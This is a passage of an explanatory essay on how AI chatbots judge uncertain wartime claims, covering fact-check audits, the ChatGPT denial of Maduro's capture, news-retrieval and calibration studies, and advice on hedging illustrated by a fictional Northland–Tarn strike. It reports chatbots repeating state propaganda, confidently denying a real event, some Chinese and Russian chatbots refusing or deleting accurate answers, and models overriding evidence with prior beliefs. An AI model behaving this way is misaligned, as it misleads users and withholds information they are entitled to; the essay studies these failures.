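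The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. A search with one good link passed, although a user might have clicked on a bad one. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries corrected most of the falsehoods, while those in Microsoft's Bing left most uncorrected.

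When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". This is a good model for handling a single-source claim because the user learned where the claim came from and could see that the source had a motive.

Meta AI handled another claim badly, although it included a caveat. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point. In its sixth paragraph, it added that it had found no official confirmation. This caveat missed the main problem, which was that the source was forged. Le Point had never published the story, and pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Searching Le Point's website would have been more useful than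 looking for a government statement.

Few users are likely to catch such errors. Only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots told Pew Research Center that they find it easy to work out what is true. Citations don't always help, because the chatbot may not explain who runs the cited site. NewsGuard examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots in September 2026, and 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). A ministry at war could also use a site like this to conceal that it is the source of a claim.

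The three-quarters figure probably overstates how well these chatbots would do in the first hours after a strike. Some of the narratives were months old, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of each one. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Censorship creates these conditions by silencing reporters while the ministry keeps publishing.

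### Old fires and fake funerals

Full Fact tests chatbots closer to when people start sharing a claim. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked several models a neutral question just before publishing each fact-check and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. The group doesn't say how many answers it checked, so the error rate is unknown.

Many of the errors concerned the war with Iran. Grok identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as Tel Aviv under Iranian missile fire. ChatGPT identified a video game clip as footage of Israel's missile defences. ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model all treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

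ChatGPT got the Glasgow fire wrong in a different way from Grok, and in more detail. It attributed the footage to the Israeli outlet N12 and gave a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. A Gemini model also dated the video to October 2024. A user who asked both might have taken the matching month as corroboration, but both were wrong, perhaps because they drew on the same mistaken page.

The models also rejected real footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published its correction. People were sharing the video with a false caption, and Gemini would have been right to say that it didn't show a recent attack. But calling it AI-generated gave users a false reason to doubt the caption, and may lead them to dismiss real footage of other fires.

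Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real, while chatbots from the same two companies said the real graves at Minab were in other countries. Making the chatbots more sceptical in general would have prevented only the first error, and making them more trusting only the second, so they needed a better way to tell real pictures from fake ones.

OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's trial, which used their developer interfaces instead of the apps that most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website answered the same questions correctly when the company tried them, but Full Fact had published its articles by then. Several models in the trial also corrected their answers once they could cite a fact-check.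 That doesn't show that they could have done so without one, and it may be impossible to publish a fact-check from a closed city.

### Asking in another language

Whether a chatbot repeats a falsehood can depend on the language of the question. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false pro-China claims, including some about the war in Iran. With neutral and leading prompts, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

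Each percentage is based on 220 answers, so the difference is about 20 answers. Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English. The versions ranged from ChatGPT-5.5 to the much older Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, so the averages don't describe any one generation of models.

The subject of a claim mattered more than the language. The chatbots repeated 35% of the false claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign outlets seldom cover Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. The Taiwan claims may have been harder, but their explanation fits Wack's finding, and state media could fill the same gap in news from a small port like Tarn.

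A study that the project Policy Genome published in January 2026 found a similar effect with Russian. The project asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine, including whether Russia's massacre of civilians at Bucha was staged. According to Nilsson-Julien's *Russia's war in Ukraine*, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers, which would be two of the seven, and gave misleading facts in 14%, which would be one. Most of its answers in English and Ukrainian were at least partly accurate.

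Western chatbots mostly avoided propaganda but sometimes treated a settled matter as a dispute between two sides. The behavior of Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, was closer to censorship. When asked in English about Bucha, it first gave an accurate answer, then deleted it and said it could not respond.

Chinese chatbots often refuse as well. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven of them failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, mainly because they declined to answer. Ten Western chatbots failed 24% of the time. Refusals can carry a government's censorship to users in countries where it has no power, even though they are neither false acceptances nor false rejections. A chatbot's refusal is therefore not a reliable sign that the evidence is unclear.

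### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In the best-known case of a chatbot rejecting a true report, ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. Shortly before nine that morning, Eastern time, Wired asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT insisted that Maduro was still in power and said the confusion might come from "sensational headlines" or "social media misinformation". Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, said the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records".

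Gemini and Claude did better. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first said the invasion "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". Claude then searched, found ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR. Its training data described Maduro as president and did not mention an invasion. But text from before that cutoff could not have mentioned his capture in January 2026, whether or not it took place. The lack of any mention should therefore not have changed how likely the model considered the capture to be, but ChatGPT treated it as evidence that the capture had not happened.

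Before counting the question itself as evidence, the model's credence would still have been low, since the United States seldom captures foreign presidents. Suppose it put the probability that such a capture had taken place since its cutoff at 1 in 500. If people are 500 times as likely to ask why it happened when it has happened as when it hasn't, the question raises the credence to about 0.5. These numbers are guesses, but even a much lower credence would have justified a search that takes a few seconds.

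Perplexity's failure may have had another cause. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and CJR explains that this may have led it to spend less computing power on the answer. If such a filter wrongly flags startling questions as abuse, major news could get a less thorough search than routine topics.

CJR rejects Wired's description of the denials as "expected behavior" and calls them a product defect. Claude's answer supports CJR's view, because Claude's training data was also about a year old, yet it corrected itself within a single reply. An old training cutoff leads to a false denial only if the chatbot also skips the search and writes as though its knowledge were current.

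The Maduro question has the same form as NPR's question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Both assume that a startling event took place. NPR rightly credited chatbots that rejected the premise about the monastery, but rejecting the premise of the Maduro question was an error because the event was real. A model can't tell the two cases apart from the wording, so it has to look for evidence. If developers train models to resist false premises and test them only on questions with false premises, they may make the models deny real events more often without noticing.

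Wired asked one question on one morning, so its test can't show how common such denials are. It was also an easy case for any chatbot that searched, since news organisations were already covering the capture and President Trump had posted a picture captioned as Maduro aboard an American warship. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* shows that fake images of the real event were circulating that day. Finding only articles about the fakes might have led a model to treat the capture as fake too. In a censored war, a search might find nothing at all, and a denial based on old training data would then look well supported.

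### 2,100 questions about the day's news

The largest of these tests used true stories. For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues had a language model write 25 questions a day for each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), based on that service's latest articles. Each of the 2,100 multiple-choice questions had five options and was about a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Six chatbots with web search answered all the questions, usually within a day of the article's publication.

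Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer most often, 95.6% of the time, and Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the small, older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. On an earlier test of current news, the best systems had reached the low 80s by 2024, though the questions were different. So by early 2026 a good chatbot could usually find a published fact within hours of its publication.

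When the researchers repeated the exercise on one day in April without the multiple-choice options, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%. A user who asks about Tarn doesn't supply a list of possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to real use.

Without web search, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the English-language questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. They could often infer a plausible answer from background knowledge. A plausible answer about last night's strike is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot found a report of it.

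Most of the errors happened because the chatbot failed to find the right page. In 38.8% of the 1,497 errors that the researchers classified, it found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it found an article on the same topic with different details and answered from that. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot used an English page that gave 10% to 12%. In a war, the same mistake could lead a chatbot to report the death toll from an earlier strike as the toll from a new one.

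Chatbots did worst in Hindi, at 79% against 89% to 91% for the other languages, and when answering in Hindi they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Lin and Blachez found the opposite problem in Mandarin, where the propaganda came from local-language sources. For Tarn, a model should search in both English and the local language and compare the results, since an English-only search can miss what residents know and local-language results can be limited to what the censor allows.

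Chatbots overrode the evidence they had found with their own beliefs or reasoning in 123 of 12,600 answers. That is about 1% of answers and 8.2% of errors, so false rejection after a successful search seems to have been rare. It was more common in Gemini 3 Pro than in the other models, making up 21.2% of its errors. The rate might be higher for news as startling as Maduro's capture, because everyday BBC stories seldom contradict a model's existing beliefs.

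The researchers then changed one detail in English-language questions to give each a false premise. One question asked what share of a policy programme the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave a figure of 53%, but attributed it to a different organisation. The researchers had added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", which was the correct choice. The table shows how four of the chatbots did. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026).

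| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on false-premise questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did little better than the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, and it accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude usually noticed the problem but often chose a wrong answer anyway. To tell whether a model had noticed, the researchers checked its reasoning, which a user might never read.

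These results look much worse than NPR's, although both tests used false premises. The likely reason is that the researchers had just invented their false details, so nobody had published a correction, whereas fact-checkers had already debunked the claims in NPR's test. The invented details were also subtler than a false story about a bombed monastery. A new wartime rumour probably falls between the two, since it may be crude but nobody has debunked it yet. Suzgun and colleagues used only 100 false-premise questions per model and describe the results as suggestive.

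The BBC had published an answer to every ordinary question in the test. The test therefore measured whether chatbots could find reported facts, not whether they could judge a claim nobody had been able to check.

### Forecasting the war with Iran

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked five models for probabilities. They picked 11 moments between 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, and 6 March, the end of its first week. For each moment, they gave the models the news that 12 outlets had published by then and asked questions about what would happen next, 42 in total, such as whether Iran might disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5, all with training cutoffs before the war, so they could not have memorised the outcomes.

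The models often relied more on military deployments and incentives than on official rhetoric. The day before the strikes that began the war, Claude argued that the American build-up was too large to be a bluff, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Gemini also overestimated the chance that Britain would join the attack, apparently because opposition politicians were demanding it. The models first predicted a quick settlement and, as the war went on, a long war of attrition, but none predicted a world war.

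Li and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for a model that always gave 50%. The models did best on economic questions, at 0.79, and worst on escalation and on political signals, at 0.67 each. The lowest score for any moment was 0.55, on 3 March, when the war had drawn in nine countries. Energy markets react to a closed strait in fairly regular ways, but it is harder to tell what a leader intends or why a ministry has made an announcement.

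The scoring method favors exaggerated estimates, a flaw the researchers partly acknowledge when they say that assertive estimates can inflate a score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an estimate of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while an estimate of 1 scores 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average score, 0.63, which may partly reflect its cautious estimates. The method also counted anything that had not happened by the cutoff as a "no", even if it might still happen later.

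The study gave the models articles as background and tested their forecasts of what would come next, so it doesn't show whether they could tell true reports from false ones. Its design could be adapted to test that.

### Scoring a model that denies everything

NewsGuard's audits and the NPR test use only false claims, so a model that called every claim false would get a perfect score. The tests are useful for comparing how often chatbots repeat propaganda, but they can't show whether a chatbot with a low error rate is good at judging claims or just tends to deny them.

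A fairer test would include thinly reported claims that later proved true. It could use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For n claims, where p is the model's probability for a claim and o is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false:

Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of (p − o)² over all the claims

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Unlike the method that Li and colleagues used, this scoring method doesn't reward exaggeration. For the event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has a worse expected score of 0.30.

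Suppose Northland makes ten single-source claims in a week, and investigators later confirm six and disprove four. The table compares five models.

| What the model says | False claims it calls likely | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every claim | 0 of 4 | 0.60 |
| 1 for every claim | 4 of 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 for every claim | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 for the true claims, 0.05 for the false | 0 of 4 | 0.30 |
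| 0.85 for the true claims, 0.2 for the false | 0 of 4 | 0.03 |

The model that always denies is wrong by 1 on each of the six true claims, so its score, the mean squared error over all ten claims, is 0.60. The last model's squared error is 0.0225 on each true claim and 0.04 on each false one, which averages to about 0.03. Both models would get full marks on a test that only checked whether they accepted the four false claims.

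The fourth model gives every true claim a higher probability than every false one, but its probabilities are so low that it scores worse than a model that answers 50% every time. Its developers could fix this by raising its probabilities, but no such adjustment would help the other model separate true claims from false ones. A single average doesn't show this difference, so testers should also publish the results for true and false claims separately. They should include many more than ten claims, since with so few, one surprising outcome would change the score a lot.

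To build such a test, researchers could collect claims on the day they appear and save everything a search returns, much as Li and colleagues saved the news at each moment of the war. They would ask models for the probability that each claim is true, then wait for evidence. Censorship would leave some claims unresolved, and the researchers should report how many. They should also ask leading questions about real events, because only those would reveal whether models tend to deny startling news.

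The test would have to use current models, because none of the results described here covers Claude Fable 5.2 or other models from the last months of 2026. Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Full Fact's trial included Gemini 2.5, and NewsGuard's Mandarin audit used Grok-2. Newer models may well search more reliably and repeat fewer falsehoods, but accepting fewer false claims would not by itself show that they recognise true claims better.

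## How an answer should express doubt

Testers can ask a model for a probability, but someone who asks a chatbot whether missiles hit Tarn usually gets a word such as "reportedly" or "unconfirmed". Readers can interpret these words very differently. Even a clear probability leaves out the quality of the evidence behind it.

### Two claims at 60%

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of two claims. The first is that the missile that hit Tarn's customs house came from Northland and wasn't a stray Southland interceptor. Investigators have examined the fragments, the radar record and four witnesses' accounts, and the evidence is mixed. The second is that Northland hit a fuel store further up the coast, and the model's only evidence for this is a single report.

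Suppose a new witness now comes forward about each event. The witness at the customs house stood beside the other four and can add little, so this account might have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 if it supports the claim and 1/1.2 if it contradicts it. The credence would move from 0.6 to 0.64 or 0.56. Nobody near the fuel store has spoken before, so a witness with a clear view might have a ratio of 8 or 1/8, which would move the credence from 0.6 to 0.92 or 0.16.

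In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later proposed a measure of resilience, which is how little a probability would change if one learned further facts from a given list. It equals 1 minus the largest change those facts could cause. If the list contains only what the new witness might say, the resilience is about 0.96 for the customs house and 0.56 for the fuel store.

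A large amount of evidence can still have low resilience. If thirty documents about the customs house all came from one archive, learning that someone had forged the archive would discredit all thirty. A model should therefore identify the discovery that would change its estimate most, not just count the documents it has read.

A claim that was very unlikely before a weak report is still unlikely after it, so an agent shouldn't move the probability towards 0.5 just because the evidence is thin. But it should tell the user that the estimate may change within the day.

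### The American rules on likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires American intelligence analysts to explain both how likely something is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They must express likelihood using one of two sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
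| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers can confuse the two. An analyst who writes "We have low confidence that Northland hit the depot" may mean that a hit is likely but the evidence is poor, while most readers would think that the missiles probably missed.

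The directive doesn't define high or low confidence. It says only that confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. A chatbot can avoid these undefined terms by describing the evidence: "Northland probably hit the depot. The main source is Northland's own defence ministry."

ODNI also asks analysts to explain why they are uncertain, which signs would change their judgment, and whether the judgment differs from an earlier one. Analysts may not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A chatbot that answers every question about the war with "I cannot verify this" would break that rule.

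The table's terms can mislead. In the air base example, Northland's announcement raised the credence in a hit from 0.2 to 0.43, which still counts as "unlikely". A user who read that a hit was "unlikely" would probably take it as a denial, although the announcement had more than doubled the probability. "A little less than an even chance" would be clearer.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate stated that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had understood the phrase to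 mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80 and another 80 to 20, with the rest in between. They had agreed on a phrase but not on how likely an invasion was. No invasion came, but that can't show whose odds were best.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to assign percentages to phrases that express likelihood. They began with 11 phrases but settled on five, because their evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions. The five were "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. They reserved "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and they wanted no adjectives in front of it.

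Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it. He had also noticed that an analyst who sees a 30% chance of something serious and writes "improbable" will sound more dismissive than intended.

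Experiments on readers support part of the poets' case. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed people sentences from UN climate reports, which defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers typically gave it a much lower probability, even when they could look up the definition. Printing the numbers beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

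Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, while analysts of a censored war may never learn whether they were right, but using a vague word instead of a percentage would not solve that problem either.

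Kent especially criticized the word "reportedly". He pointed out that analysts handled scores of reports a day, ranging from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense, so the word alone doesn't show how credible a claim is. "Northland reportedly hit the depot" could be based on a ministry's boast or on three photographers' pictures.

### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

A model could use hedging words differently from people and still be useful. If "perhaps" always meant a confidence of about 0.8 in one model's answers, its users could learn this. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether any used hedging words with consistent meanings of its own.

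They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question several more times. If two of ten further answers contradicted the sentence, the confidence was 0.8. They averaged these figures over the model's sentences containing a particular phrase, such as "I think", and then checked how far the average was from the model's confidence in new sentences containing that phrase.

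Depending on the model, the typical gap was between 0.08 and 0.16 on the same kind of task and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different kind. GPT-5's gap rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so the choice of phrase conveyed little about the model's confidence.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order from one task to another. But the rankings included sentences with no hedge at all, which accounted for much of the similarity. When Liu and Cohan left these sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It did not fall for one small Qwen model. For most of the models, then, users can learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

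This measure of confidence can mislead when a claim has a single source. A chatbot that reads the same forty copies of Northland's announcement each time may well give the same answer each time, and the method would then count it as confident. So even a model whose words perfectly matched its internal confidence could sound sure about a claim with only one source.

Asking for numbers avoids the problem of interpreting words, but the numbers can be wrong too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 on six sets of questions. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

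The size of the error depended on how hard the question was. The researchers asked models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from US government life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Between these two tasks, the real probability rose by about 82 percentage points, but the models' confidence rose by only 46.

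If a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, telling it to be less confident about everything would improve its answers to the hard questions but worsen its answers to the easy ones. In a war, such a model would be too sure that a missile killed a general an hour ago, which is hard to establish, and too hesitant about whether Northland's ministry made an announcement, which is easy to establish.

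Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and their confidence matched their accuracy much more closely. On the lifespan questions, they averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the other models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. Newer models may do better still. But someone predicting a lifespan can rely on stable death rates, and no similar figures exist for the accuracy of ministries' announcements in a new war.

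In another test, which was closer to judging a report, the models read answers that someone else had supplied, about half of them false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. According to Michael and colleagues, the models tended to put this probability too high. A model with the same tendency would lean towards false acceptance when a user pastes in a claim about Tarn.

### What developers ask of their models

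OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells a model to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

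The best wording depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which the ranking doesn't show. Suppose a developer scores the five outcomes at 10, 7, 0, −5 and −20. If a claim has a probability of 0.6, a hedged "yes" has an expected score of 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 5, or 2.2, while a confident "yes" scores −2. At a probability of 0.9, the confident answer scores 7 and the hedged one 5.8. With these scores, a model should hedge until its credence reaches about 0.83. It should never refuse a yes-or-no question, because even at 0.5 a hedged guess scores 1 and a refusal scores 0. But at 0.5, an accurate account of evidence that points neither way would be more useful to the user than a guess, and the ranking doesn't include that kind of answer.

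Of the two OpenAI examples that bear on censorship, the better guide is the one about Tiananmen Square, in which the model describes the 1989 protests and massacre and explains that China heavily censors discussion of them. In the other, a user asks why a company wants to buy another. The recommended answer reports what is known, suggests possible reasons and adds that neither company has officially confirmed anything. A similar caveat would mislead a user asking about Tarn, since Southland's officials would try to hide a hit.

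Under the same document, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a lie of omission. A chatbot would come close to that if it knew about Southland's law but mentioned only the lack of local reports.

By default, OpenAI's models should avoid percentages and use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". This prevents false precision, but Kent's experience and the tests of readers and models suggest that such phrases convey probability poorly. "More likely than not" is ordinary English and has a clear lower limit. When someone's safety depends on the answer, a rough figure such as "about two chances in three" would be better.

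According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision of the document clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions like the one about Maduro's capture, where the premise looked false but was true. In March the company updated one of ChatGPT's models to reduce unnecessary caveats. Removing stock warnings would help users, but removing attributions such as "according to Northland" would not.

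Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. It says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, avoid false balance, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target as well as a description, and notes that calibrated expression of uncertainty may need its own training techniques. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the written rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with models as judges, and found "significant and consistent discrepancies" between the models' behaviour and their developers' guidelines. OpenAI also lets an explicit instruction override its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, although some deception would break its usage policies. A company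 that built a chatbot for Northland's state broadcaster might try to give such an instruction.

### Four hedges that mislead

A disclaimer on every answer gives no information about any particular answer. Michael and colleagues quote ChatGPT's standing notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It appears whether the user has asked for the capital of France or the number of dead in Tarn, so its likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule is 1. Users learn to skip such warnings and may then skip a specific one that matters. If a model adds "the situation is developing" to an answer, it should name the development it expects, such as a satellite image due tomorrow.

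"Northland says it hit the depot, and Southland denies it" gives the two claims equal weight, which is reasonable when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose, though, a satellite photograph shows the depot in ruins and three unconnected residents have filmed it burning. The sentence is still accurate, but it suggests the probability that Northland hit the depot is near 0.5, when the model's estimate might be 0.98. The model should begin with the photograph and then mention the denial. OpenAI's rule that models should give each position attention in proportion to its evidence would require this.

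A model can also apply "unverified" to one side only, as in "Northland struck a depot at Tarn, while Southland's claim to have shot down two missiles remains unverified." If both claims come from ministries and nobody outside has checked either, the wording favours Northland. Developers can test for this by swapping the countries' names and checking whether the hedging depends on the evidence or on the country. They shouldn't require the same number of hedges for each side, because one ministry's claims may have better support.

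A model that calls a claim "unverified" should say why, even when it applies the word fairly. The word can mean that nobody has looked, that soldiers turned the reporters back, or that investigators looked carefully and found nothing. Only the last is much evidence against the claim.

Attribution is misleading when it hides the source's interest. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl told a group of US congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die. The public knew her only as Nayirah. More than a year later it emerged that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, and investigators found no good evidence for the story. The attribution "a Kuwaiti girl said" was accurate, but it left out that her family represented a government seeking military help.

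For the same reason, the model should write "Northland's defence ministry, which fired the missiles" for Tarn, not just "officials say". Mentioning a source's motive once is usually enough, because repeating it every time would be tedious and could make a true statement sound like a lie.

### Atrocity reports

Hedging a true report of an atrocity can help those who deny it. A survivor may find the word "alleged" cruel, and a denier can quote it as though someone had found the survivor's story doubtful.

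The Riegner telegram of August 1942 is a terrible precedent. Gerhart Riegner of the World Jewish Congress sent it from Geneva to report information from a German industrialist about a German plan to murder all the Jews in occupied Europe. He described the informant as generally reliable but added that he couldn't confirm the report. The State Department decided not to pass the message on to its intended recipient, the American leader Rabbi Stephen Wise. Wise received it through London, and an American official then asked him to wait for confirmation before making it public. He announced the news in late November, when the mass murder had been under way for more than a year.

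Riegner's caveat was honest, and it helped the officials judge how good the source was. But they were wrong to treat a lack of confirmation as a reason to keep the report quiet, since other accounts of mass killings had already reached London. A model can make that mistake less likely by giving a probability along with the caveat. If it writes only "Nobody has confirmed this", readers may assume that the claim is false. It could instead write "This is probably true, and the army has kept everyone who could confirm it out of the area".

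Hedging only what is uncertain also helps. The evidence may establish that soldiers killed villagers but leave unclear whether they killed 40 or 90, and who gave the order. Writing "the reported massacre" would then cast doubt on the killing itself, not just the number. Deniers will quote answers selectively regardless, so each sentence should be accurate on its own. Once the evidence is overwhelming, the hedge should go, because writing "alleged" at a credence of 0.99 understates the evidence.

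The opposite objection is that plain statements help propagandists. Governments at war invent or embellish atrocities because such stories win support, as the incubator story did for Kuwait. A model that repeats one as fact makes it look like an independent finding. When the story turns out to be false, people have more reason to doubt the next report, which may be true.

This is a good argument against stating a claim more firmly than the evidence allows, but a model can still state a well-supported claim plainly. Governments also exploit real deaths, as Iran's did after the Minab school strike. If a model left out every fact that helped one side, it would omit a large part of what happens in any war.

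Calling a claim "probably" true at a credence of 0.6 will seem too weak to the survivors if the claim is true, and will have spread a lie if it is false. The model has to answer without evidence that settles which harm will follow. Matching the wording to the credence at least avoids deliberately making either harm worse.

### Rewriting an answer about Tarn

Suppose it is now evening. Northland has announced that it destroyed the depot, the freighter captain has reported a fireball, and Southland has denied everything. A user asks whether the strike happened, and a chatbot replies:

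> Reports conflict about an alleged strike in Tarn. Officials say a depot was destroyed, but this has been denied and has not been independently verified. The situation is evolving, so trusted news sources may have newer information.

The statements in this reply are accurate, but the user learns almost nothing from them. The reply doesn't identify the officials or mention the captain, and it sends the user to news sites that are all repeating one announcement. A better answer would be:

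> Northland's missiles probably hit the depot, though I can't tell how badly they damaged it. The main source is Northland's defence ministry, which knows where it aimed but wants its missiles to look effective and has exaggerated damage before. The news stories I found all repeat its statement. Before the announcement, a ship's captain anchored offshore separately reported a fireball behind the port, but he couldn't see what was burning. Southland denies that anything happened, but it has hidden losses before. People in Tarn can go to prison for publishing what they saw, so the lack of local reports is only weak evidence that nothing happened. This answer could change quickly, since a satellite image of the depot would resolve most of the doubt.

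The word "probably" is based on the earlier ratios for the announcement (3), the captain's report (8) and the denial (1/3), which together raise a prior of 0.2 to a credence of about 0.67. Directive 203 would call that "likely". The answer uses separate sentences for this judgment and for the warning that it could change, as the directive recommends for likelihood and confidence.

The warning is justified. Suppose a satellite image would show fresh ruins with probability 0.9 if missiles had hit the depot and 0.02 if they had not. Seeing ruins would then raise the credence to about 0.99. Suppose also that the image would show undamaged roofs with probability 0.02 if missiles had hit the depot and 0.95 if they had not. Seeing undamaged roofs would then lower the credence to about 0.04.

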